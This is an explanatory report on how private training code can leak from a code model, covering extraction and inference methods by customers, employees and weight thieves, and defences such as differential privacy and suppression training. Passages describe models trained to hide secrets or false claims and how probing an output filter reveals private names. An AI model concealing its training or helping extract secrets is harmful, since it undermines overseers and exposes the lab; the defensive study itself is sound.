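An outsider can learn more from several details of a system together than from each one separately. Parallelism settings control how a job divides a model among chips. In the example, the job splits each layer across 8 chips and the stack of layers into 12 groups, so one copy of the model occupies 96 chips. The invented configuration file specifies 96 nodes of 8 chips, enough for eight copies. If each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory and training needs about 16 bytes per parameter, a common rule of thumb, the model has at most about 480 billion parameters. This limit doesn't hold if the lab spreads some of the data structures used in training across the copies.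 But an outsider could still learn something about the model's approximate size from the two parallelism settings, though neither states it.

An outsider can't tell from a script alone whether its method worked. A lab's repositories contain failed experiments and long searches over settings, so a learning rate in a model's output could be one that the engineers rejected. Data-mixing code could also have been rejected, although a function that many other files call is more likely to be in use.

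### Size, observability, transferability and shelf life

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list properties that affect how easily an algorithmic insight leaks and how much it is worth to an adversary. Some concern the organisation, such as how many employees need access to the insight and whether it exists in code, in documents or only in people's heads. Four others apply directly to what a model might write.

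The size of an insight most clearly affects how much of it an outsider could recover. A tuning trick such as a warm-up schedule fits on one line, so a single script could disclose all of it. A training pipeline of 30,000 lines, at about ten tokens a line, is as long as 6,000 of the 50-token passages in the extraction tests. Even if a model had a 99% chance of reproducing each passage after the previous one, its chance of reproducing them all would be 0.99⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻²⁷. An outsider might still collect fragments and work out the general design, which is often more valuable than the exact code.

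Observability is whether outsiders can detect an insight from a system's behaviour. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give a subtle training trick as an example of an insight that is almost invisible from outside, because it leaves no obvious signature. Training a model on the lab's own code could expose such a trick. For example, outsiders can't see a warm-up schedule in a model's answers on unrelated topics, but a model trained on the configuration file can write out the schedule.

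Transferability is how well an insight works on other models, hardware and tasks. Parallelism settings chosen for one type of chip and one network may be useless elsewhere. A rule for mixing training data probably transfers better because it doesn't depend on the hardware.

Shelf life is how long the insight stays valuable before the field overtakes it or somebody else discovers it. For language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that pace, a trick that saves 20% of the compute is worth

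8 × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 2.6 months

of the field's average progress. A rival could still combine it with other improvements, so it doesn't become worthless after that time.

A secret can be valuable and still hard to protect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, is compact enough to leak in a conversation at a party. A model that can reveal only a line or two of code could therefore still cause a serious loss. But to benefit from a training recipe, the recipient needs compute, data and skilled engineers, or a buyer who has them. Most of a lab's customers would have no practical use for a leaked schedule.

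### From one script to a belief about the lab

Suppose an outsider wants to know whether a lab uses a particular setting, X. Before seeing any output, the outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that it does. The outsider also guesses that the lab's model would write X in 60% of its scripts if the lab uses X, and in 15% if it doesn't. These numbers are invented. If the model writes X in one script, Bayes' rule gives

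Suppose the prior probability that a lab uses X is 0.2, and that a script has X with probability 0.6 if the lab uses it and 0.15 if it doesn't. If the script has X, the probability that the lab uses X is then (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.24 = 0.5.

Seeing X in one script raises an outsider's belief that the lab uses it from 20% to 50%. X is four times as likely to appear if the lab uses it as if it doesn't, so the odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1.

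The outsider should not multiply the odds by four again for each new script that contains X, because the two rates are guesses about models in general and every script comes from the same weights. If the outsider knew both rates exactly, the multiplication would be correct, and the belief would be 80% after two scripts and 94% after three. A large enough sample would then show whether the model's rate was 60% or 15%.

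Suppose, as an extreme case, that each model either always writes X or never does, and that 60% of models from labs that use X always write it, compared with 15% of models from other labs. The first script that contains X still raises the outsider's belief to 50%. That script also shows that the model always writes X, so the next thousand scripts will contain it whether or not the lab uses it, and the belief stays at 50%.

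Real models fall somewhere between these cases. Repeated sampling shows how often one model writes X, but not why. If the model picked up X from public tutorials, their influence affects every script it writes.

To separate the causes, the outsider needs a reference model that hasn't seen the lab's code. If such a model writes X in 55% of its scripts, then 15% was a poor guess, and the belief after one script is only

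0.12 / (0.12 + 0.55 × 0.8) ≈ 0.21.

The outsider has learned almost nothing from the observation. For a private name that other models would write in, say, 0.1% of scripts, the same calculation gives 99%. An outsider can therefore be much more confident about a private name like heron-west than about a learning rate.

Good reference models are hard to find. Another company's model differs in many ways besides the private code. Public models differ even in whether they choose TensorFlow or PyTorch, and private code isn't needed to explain that difference. An earlier model from the same lab is more similar, but the lab may have trained it on the same repositories.

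### Estimating what the training data contains

An outsider could try to estimate what share of the training data has some property, which researchers call property inference. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) tested this on conversations between patients and doctors in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* They fine-tuned three open models on sets of 6,500 conversations in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were female, then tried to recover that percentage.

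Their simplest method needs only ordinary access to the model. They gave it three openings typical of a medical conversation, collected 2,000 outputs for each, had GPT-4o label the patient's gender, and averaged the results, excluding outputs where the gender was unclear.

Accuracy depended on which text the model had learned to predict. When Llama 3 8B trained on the whole conversation, the average error was between 0.6 and 1.3 percentage points, and 500 outputs were enough to bring it below 2 points. Errors were much larger when the models trained only on the doctors' answers. For an older Llama model, the average error was 36.5 points when the true female share was 30%, 15.5 points when it was 50%, and 1.5 points when it was 70%. An estimate of about two thirds in every case would produce those errors. The model's outputs were 64.2% female before fine-tuning, so the method had mostly measured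 the original model.

Huang and colleagues also tested a stronger method. They trained at least 35 additional models on similar conversations with known percentages, then used the frequency of certain words to learn how a model's output relates to its data. For the older model, this method's estimates of the same three shares were off by 11.4, 7.3 and 6.9 points. It was much more accurate than the simple method at 30% but less accurate at 70%, where the simple method had come close only because the original model's habit happened to match the data. To use the stronger method, an outsider needs similar data and must know the size of the fine-tuning set and which original model was used. Using the wrong original model raised the error from about 7 points to about 20. Asking the fine-tuned model for the percentage gave errors of up to 23 points.

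For code, the property could be the share of launch scripts that use a certain optimizer. A customer could request 500 launch scripts and count how many use it. But while the medical prompts elicited the kind of text the models had just trained on, a model asked for a launch script also draws on public code. The count would reflect both the lab's code and public code, in proportions the customer wouldn't know.

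The training method could also distort the count. IBM's semantic-scope method, for example, would rarely train a model to write import lines, so the imports the model writes might mainly reflect what it learned before that training.

Habits that the original model lacked may be especially hard to measure. In a related test, childbirth came up in 10.6% of the conversations but in only 0.28% of what Llama 3 wrote before fine-tuning. Even after Llama 3 was trained on whole conversations, the estimate for childbirth was off by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for mental disorders. Huang and colleagues suspect that earlier safety training had suppressed the topic of childbirth.

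Later training can also stop a model's output from reflecting the data it was trained on earlier. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) used preference training and reinforcement learning to move the proportions in a model's output toward a chosen target without changing the fine-tuning data. This shift was deliberate, but a lab that trains its model to write portable code for customers could cause a similar one by accident. The frequency of a setting in a finished model's scripts therefore does not directly measure its frequency in the lab's repositories.

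### Traces inside a fine-tuned model

Someone with the weights can examine the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes at every layer as it processes a text, instead of relying on what it writes. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared activations before and after fine-tuning.

They ran both versions of a model on 10,000 samples of ordinary text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions, j, they calculated the average difference at a middle layer:

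δⱼ = average of (hⱼ after fine-tuning − hⱼ before),

where hⱼ is the list of activations at position j. They then translated the difference into related words, or added a multiple of it to the model's activations while it wrote. When they did this to a model trained on false facts about baking and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about cake.

The researchers tested whether these clues were useful by giving them to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. The agent identified the broad purpose of 91% of the 33 test models with only five questions to each pair of models. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no access to the activations identified 39%. The details were harder to identify, and the agent with the clues earned a high grade on only 30% of the models.

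The traces may be less clear in a lab's model. The test models had trained on narrow material, such as documents about one set of false facts, and the researchers consider the traces a form of overfitting to that shared subject. Broad chat training left little or no trace, and training for a particular domain left a partial one. The agents failed when the researchers mixed the fine-tuning text with an equal amount of ordinary text. Google mixed some of Gemini's original data into its internal training, which would probably weaken the traces.

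*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works better than the activation method on mixed data, even with twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning text. It uses logits, the scores a model gives to every possible next token before they are converted to probabilities. At each position in a collection of ordinary texts, the method subtracts the original model's score for each token from the fine-tuned model's score and records the tokens whose scores rose most. The tokens recorded most often indicate what the fine-tuning was about. About 1,000 texts, with 30 positions from each, are enough.

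The most relevant test used a Llama model that other researchers had trained on 52 false claims about what AI reward models prefer, then trained again to hide them. A single pass found words related to at least a third of the claims, including several about code, such as "Kotlin", "Swift" and "Scala". But a reader couldn't tell from the word "Kotlin" that the claim was that reward models penalise nullable types. The same method might show that a lab's model had been trained on a tool called heron, but this would be only a clue about which scripts to request next.

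*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) used a second model to turn activation differences into sentences. Each test model had been fine-tuned to conceal one secret word, and for most of them the sentences contained that word, even though the fine-tuned model hadn't written anything. This is closer to recovering a private name, but each test model's training centred on a single secret. The method did worse than the best alternatives on a broader test of detecting harmful fine-tuning.

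Most of these models were built only for research, but Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, also examined ordinary released models. They subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned weights and looked for the directions of greatest change. In versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama, they found fine-tuning emphases that they believe nobody had documented, including mathematics, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They checked their findings against OLMo's public fine-tuning data. An outsider can therefore find some traces of real training in the weights, at least at the level of topics.

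A thief might not need the lab's actual files. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used the original and fine-tuned weights to select public documents that would train a similar model. Models trained on the selected documents scored 80% on a news classification task, compared with 65% for randomly selected documents and a target benchmark of 88%. For a lab's model, this method could point to public training scripts that resemble the private ones. It couldn't recover heron-west, because it can only select text that is already public.

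### Who could use each method

The three kinds of outsider have different options.

| Method | Customer | Employee without repository access | Thief with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read names and settings in scripts | Yes | Yes, and may recognise the names | Yes |
| Estimate proportions from many outputs | Yes, but with a poor reference model | Yes, and may have a good reference model | Yes |
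| Compare the scores of all tokens | Usually no | Usually no | Yes, with the original model |
| Compare activations or weights | No | No | Yes, with the original model |

An employee who can use both an ordinary model and one customised on the company's code can make a close comparison between them. Google offered both during its trial. The employee may also know enough about the company to recognise which names are real.

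The thief has the most powerful methods but needs an original model for comparison. That model is easy to get if the company fine-tuned a public one. If a lab added its code midway through training its own model, the right comparison is an unfinished version that the lab has probably never released. The thief would have to steal that version too or use a less similar model. A less similar model can work when the training was narrow, since Minder and colleagues still identified the purpose of their test models when they compared them with versions from before chat training.

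### Old code, small scripts and invented names

Even a setting that came from a lab's repositories may be out of date. Repositories keep old files, and a model trained on five years of launch scripts may default to the settings that were common in the first four. This is a strong reason to doubt that any single value is current, so values that change often lose most of their usefulness. Names and structure are less affected because labs have less reason to change them. An outsider could also compare successive models for new defaults, although Amplifying's surveys show that defaults can change even between models with the same training cutoff.

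The engineer with the email classifier wants a program that runs on one machine. An outsider could infer almost nothing about a frontier training run from the right learning rate for that program, because a lab's own engineers would use different settings for the two jobs. The same is true of other numbers that depend on scale, but a private import, a storage path or a way of resuming after a crash may be the same in small and large jobs. Someone deliberately looking for a lab's practices can also ask the model to write code for a large training run.

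Models also invent plausible names and numbers, and a customer can't look inside the repository to check. If heron-west appears in answers to differently worded requests and no other model produces it, the model probably didn't invent it. A stock placeholder such as "my-cluster" would also recur, but other models would write it too. Job adverts, conference talks or the lab's public code might contain the same name. A thief could also read the token probabilities, which helped Nie and colleagues distinguish real keys from invented ones. None of these checks works well for a learning rate of 2.2e-4, because it is a plausible number and many public scripts use similar values.

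Finally, Banerjee argued that a thief who can take a lab's weights may not need to study them, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues provide some support for this. They explain that a lab can keep its weights on a few secured servers, while its insights are spread across laptops, documents, messages and people's memories. A lab might also reasonably protect its weights more strictly than its insights. Anyone who got past the stricter protection could probably have taken the code too, and the original files would be more complete and reliable than anything recovered from the model.

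The objection is weaker when someone gets the weights without breaking into the lab, for example because a company published a fine-tuned model or ran it on a partner's servers. It doesn't apply to customers or to employees without repository access, who can't simply take the files. They also have the weakest methods, so the risk they pose is mostly limited to what they can read in the model's answers: recognisable names, parts of a system's layout, and an occasional setting that they can't easily verify.

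## Ways to reduce what the model gives away

A lab can act before, during or after training, or at deployment, to reduce what its model gives away. Early measures keep private code out of the weights, while later ones leave it there and try to stop the model from reproducing it.

### Leaving files out

The surest measure is to exclude sensitive repositories from the training data. A model can't copy, rebuild or imitate files it never trained on, no matter who is asking or what access they have.

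Finding all the sensitive material is the hard part. The contents of a launch script also appear in design documents, code reviews and logs, all of which Google included in its internal training data. Other teams' code may also import the private module, so its name would remain in repositories that nobody considers sensitive.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five security levels for algorithmic insights, each meant to resist a more capable attacker than the last. The second level already calls for a lab to review any use of highly sensitive insights as training data and to keep the resulting models inside the same security boundary. The third level adds formal sensitivity labels for insights and related documents, and a lab could use those labels to filter its training data.

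### Replacing names and values

A lab that wants to train on a file can first replace its private details. Suppose a script contains these lines:

```
import heron_train
heron_train.start_run(cluster="heron-west", peak_lr=2.2e-4)
```

The lab could turn them into this:

```
import module_17
module_17.start_run(cluster="CLUSTER_A", peak_lr=VALUE_3)
```

A model trained on the second version can't reveal the module's name, the cluster or the learning rate, even to someone who steals it. But renaming produces a Type 2 clone, which has the same structure as the original. If a function in the module raises the share of code late in training, it still does so after every name has changed, and a competitor can use the idea without knowing what the lab calls it.

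Renaming also makes the model less helpful to the lab's engineers, because it would suggest importing placeholders such as module_17 instead of the real modules. Their coding tool could translate the placeholders back using a list stored outside the model, and show each person only the names they are allowed to see. No study covered here tests this.

Wang and colleagues tested a method that hides some of the logic as well. Before fine-tuning on their private hardware designs, they applied logic locking, which adds an input for a secret key to a circuit so that it works properly only with the right key. The locking software can compute a constant from the key, make the outcome of a condition depend on the key, or pair a real operation with a dummy one and use the key to select between them. Depending on the settings, it locked between 513 and 551 modules and left the rest unchanged because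 it couldn't process them.

With locking, the models' average equivalence score fell by almost 10 percentage points, with drops of 3 to 14 points depending on the combination of settings. That score compares the output with the locked designs, so it doesn't directly measure how much of the originals still leaked. Some models also wrote designs without the lock, which defeats its purpose.

In the setting that had produced the best code, locking lowered the quality score by 10.8 points on average. Training on the private designs had raised that score by only 5 to 11 points, depending on the number of attempts. The tests of locked models used locked designs, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that locking cancelled most or all of the benefit of using the private designs.

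### Removing duplicates

Removing repeated text should reduce verbatim copying for all three kinds of outsider, but not enough if the software compares only whole files. Catal and colleagues removed exact and near duplicates from their training data, and their models still memorized licences far more than anything else. A likely reason is that files with the same licence header can differ everywhere else. A hundred training scripts that share one block of settings could differ in the same way, so a lab would need to compare short blocks as well.

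Textual deduplication also keeps functions that apply the same rule in different words. Meeus and colleagues linked these functions to functional memorization, so they suggest semantic deduplication, which compares functions' numerical embeddings and keeps only one function from each group of very similar ones. In their analysis, they counted two functions as semantic duplicates if the cosine similarity of their embeddings was at least 0.9, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction.

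This is still a proposal, as Meeus and colleagues didn't retrain a model on deduplicated code and left the best threshold to later work. A strict threshold would miss many restatements, but loosening it would discard functions that only look alike. The method could also remove useful training data, since a model would learn how a lab launches jobs from the lab's many similar launch scripts.

### Differential privacy

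Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model. Private training computes a separate weight adjustment for each example, instead of one for the whole batch as in ordinary training. It then shrinks any adjustments that are too large, averages them all and adds random noise. A snippet that appears once can therefore change the weights only slightly, and the noise hides most of that change.

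The parameter epsilon, written ε, sets the strength of the guarantee. Let D be a set of training examples, D′ the same set with one example removed, and A the training procedure, whose result is partly random. For every set S of possible trained models,

P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ,

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. The term δ allows for a small chance that the stricter guarantee fails. Leaving δ aside, adding or removing one example can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 2.7 when it is 1, and about 22,000 when it is 10. A smaller ε therefore gives stronger protection and requires more noise. Because the guarantee applies to the weights themselves, it still holds after someone steals them.

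Catal and colleagues fine-tuned each of their six code models four times, once without differential privacy and once at each of those three values of ε. They set δ to 1 divided by the number of training samples, which is lenient because a procedure that published one training sample at random would also satisfy it.

Differential privacy reduced memorization sharply even at ε = 10, where its formal guarantee is very weak. Memorization fell by about 70% for licences and almost 100% for import statements, but only about 20% for control flow (conditions and loops). Lowering ε further made little difference. Catal and colleagues conclude that the reduction doesn't vary significantly between types of content, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. If private code behaves the same way, differential privacy would hide imports much better than decision logic.

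The models did not perform significantly worse on HumanEval or on 45 programming problems drawn from the fine-tuning repositories. But with six models, a difference could be statistically significant only if all six changed in the same direction, so the test could easily miss a moderate decline. Perplexity, which rises when a model assigns lower probability to the real code, did get significantly worse at ε = 1 and ε = 0.1. Those models had evidently learned less about the repositories' code, possibly including its local conventions.

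Training time and energy use rose slightly, but the increases weren't statistically significant. All the models used LoRA, which trains few parameters, so the separate calculation for each example may take more time and energy in full fine-tuning.

The guarantee covers one sample of up to 1,024 tokens. If the same import line appears in k samples, the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε). With ε = 0.1 and 1,000 samples, that is e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³, which is too large to guarantee anything. The model may therefore still reproduce a convention repeated across thousands of files. Memorized imports nearly disappeared, which is encouraging, but the test measured whether models completed passages from their true prefixes, not whether they would choose a repository's own module in a new script. A lab could treat a whole repository as one example, but this would require much more noise.

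### Suppressing what an audit finds

If an audit shows that a finished model reproduces private functions, the lab can train it to stop. Meeus and colleagues tried this on OLMo 3 32B, using the 275 Python functions it had memorized textually or functionally.

They compared two methods. Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes the memorized version less likely and puts nothing in its place. Direct preference optimization (DPO) also makes a preferred version more likely. Let r(y) = log(p(y)/p₀(y)), where p₀(y) is the probability the model gave to version y before suppression and p(y) is the probability it gives now. For each function, training tries to minimise one of these quantities:

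NPO: −(2/β) · log σ(−β · r(memorized))

DPO: −log σ(β · [r(preferred) − r(memorized)])

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, here 0.1, is a fixed setting.

The team tried three sources of preferred versions. The table shows how much usefulness the model kept, on a scale where the original model scores 1 and the reference model scores 0.65.

| Method | Preferred version | Usefulness kept |
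|---|---|---|
| NPO | None | About 0.75 |
| DPO | The reference model's answer | About 0.75 |
| DPO | A different answer from the same model | About 0.80 |
| DPO | A rewrite by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Above 0.90 |

The first three scores are for models whose memorization had fallen to about the reference model's level. Meeus and colleagues call the reduction in the last row only meaningful, so its higher score may partly reflect weaker suppression. The rewrites had to follow different logic from the originals, although the paper's main text calls them functionally equivalent. For 27% of the functions, no rewrite qualified, so the reference model's answer was used instead.

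The usefulness score averages three measures: HumanEval, a second set of short Python problems, and how closely the model's answers to 200 other prompts match the original model's wording. A model that kept its full programming ability but matched that wording only as well as the reference model did would score (1 + 1 + 0.35)/3, or 0.78. The scores of 0.75 and 0.80 therefore don't show how much programming ability the models lost.

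The tests can also make suppression look more complete than it is. If the model writes a warm-up of 3,001 steps instead of 3,000, its function returns a slightly different learning rate at almost every warm-up step. The execution test could count that as successful suppression, even though the model has revealed the lab's setting to within one step.

Suppression works on functions the lab has already found, and mainly keeps customers and employees from seeing them. A lab could try to extend it to conventions by training the model on pairs of scripts, to prefer the one that uses a public library over the one that uses the private module. The preferred scripts should contain no private code, because Pappu and colleagues found that a model can memorize examples from this kind of training.

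### Filtering the answers

A duplicate-matching filter compares each answer with an index of private code and blocks long matches. A minimum match length of 60 words, as in GitHub's early study, would let short private passages through, while a much shorter minimum would block ordinary public code.

The lab can search each answer for a list of distinctive names, which would catch heron-west on its own. It could also check that every import exists in a public package index or the user's own project. Neither check would catch private functions rewritten in new words, and text matching would miss most of them too. An internal convention such as the RunSettings class contains nothing secret for a filter to find.

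A visible filter can leak information. A customer could identify real cluster names by asking the model to print guesses one at a time and noting which ones the filter blocks. The customer learns less if the software instead replaces the answer with one that uses a public library.

### Fetching private code instead of learning it

Model weights have no per-user permissions, so a lab can train its assistant only on public code and have it fetch private files when needed, using the permissions of the person asking. An employee who can't open a repository then gets nothing from it, and an administrator can withdraw an employee's access when they change teams. The security levels of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include access controls based on a person's role and, at later levels, on details such as their project, location and device. A retrieval system could apply the same rules.

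Zhu and colleagues' experiment suggests that an agent can learn local conventions from retrieved examples, but only if the software retrieves files from the right part of the project. Retrieval also has to be fast, and GitHub found it too slow for suggestions that appear while someone types.

Retrieval replaces reproduction from the weights with a risk of context leakage, through attacks such as CamoLeak.

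If training is necessary, the lab can keep a separate model for each compartment (a body of information with its own list of authorised people). A cheaper option is to use one public model with a LoRA add-on for each compartment, which the software loads only for that compartment's members. Each add-on would learn from less code than a company-wide model, and the Apache and Spring experiments suggest this would make its completions less accurate.

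### RAND's security levels

The levels are cumulative. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues present them as a rough guide to the defenses different attackers would require, and warn against using them as a compliance checklist. For each level, the table lists the measures that apply directly to AI models and coding assistants, and how teams are separated.

| Level | AI models and assistants | Separation between teams |
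|---|---|---|
| 1 | Internal test models stay off the public internet or behind strong authentication | None |
| 2 | Review of sensitive training data; the resulting models stay inside the security boundary | Informal sharing on a need-to-know basis |
| 3 | Nothing further | Documented compartments, with codewords and access that software enforces |
| 4 | No outside cloud-based coding assistants for work with sensitive insights | Separate encryption keys; few or no shared services |
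| 5 | Nothing further | Separate staff, facilities and suppliers for the most sensitive compartments |

RAND illustrates the levels with an imaginary company. Dr. Chen, who works on training data, needs to know how a secret training recipe depends on the data. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel. At level 2, the recipe team's leader gives her a summary. At level 3, she gets a sanitised summary through a channel that logs the transfer. At level 4, two people must approve the transfer, and her copy carries a marker that would identify it if it leaked. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe.

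Suppose both teams use one assistant trained on their repositories. Dr. Chen could ask it for a training script and receive part of the recipe, with no transfer for anyone to approve or log. The level 2 rule on training data wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because the security boundary could be the whole company. The level 4 ban on cloud assistants wouldn't either, since the company could run the shared assistant on its own machines. The best protection is the level 4 measure that minimises shared databases, file systems and services between highly sensitive compartments, if the company counts a trained model as a shared service.

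Level 4 also includes canary traps, slightly altered versions of training recipes or settings that an organisation plants and watches for elsewhere. A lab could search its own model's answers for them. If an altered setting appeared in an answer to an ordinary request, the lab would know that the model had learned it and which file it came from.

### If someone steals the weights

The next table gives a judgement of whether each measure would protect private code from each kind of outsider. These judgements are based mainly on how the measures work.

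| Measure | Customer | Employee without repository access | Thief with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluding files | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Replacing names and values | Yes, but not the logic | Yes, but not the logic | Yes, but not the logic |
| Removing duplicates | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Differential privacy | Mainly for rare snippets | Mainly for rare snippets | Mainly for rare snippets |
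| NPO or DPO | For the functions treated | For the functions treated | Probably not |
| Output filter | For listed names and close copies | Only if it checks permissions | No |
| Retrieval with permissions | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the thief also takes the files |
| Separate models | Yes, if the customer's model has no private code | Yes | Limits the loss to the stolen model |

Someone who steals the model can run it without the lab's filters. Suppression is a little harder to remove, but Liu and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can bring back text that instruction tuning had hidden. Meeus and colleagues didn't test whether NPO and DPO resist fine-tuning better. They trained the suppression as a LoRA add-on, so if a lab stored it separately from the main weights, a thief could leave it out.

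These measures also make the model less useful to the lab's engineers, because the line that exposes the lab is often the one they want. If the model can't write `import heron_train`, the engineers have to add the line themselves or wait for a retrieval system to supply it.

Customers have no use for the private module, so a lab loses little by keeping it out of the model it sells. The model may lose some general programming skill if the lab's repositories contain unusually good code. The choice is harder for an in-house assistant, which the lab trains on the code so that it learns the conventions. Some employees aren't supposed to see all of that code.
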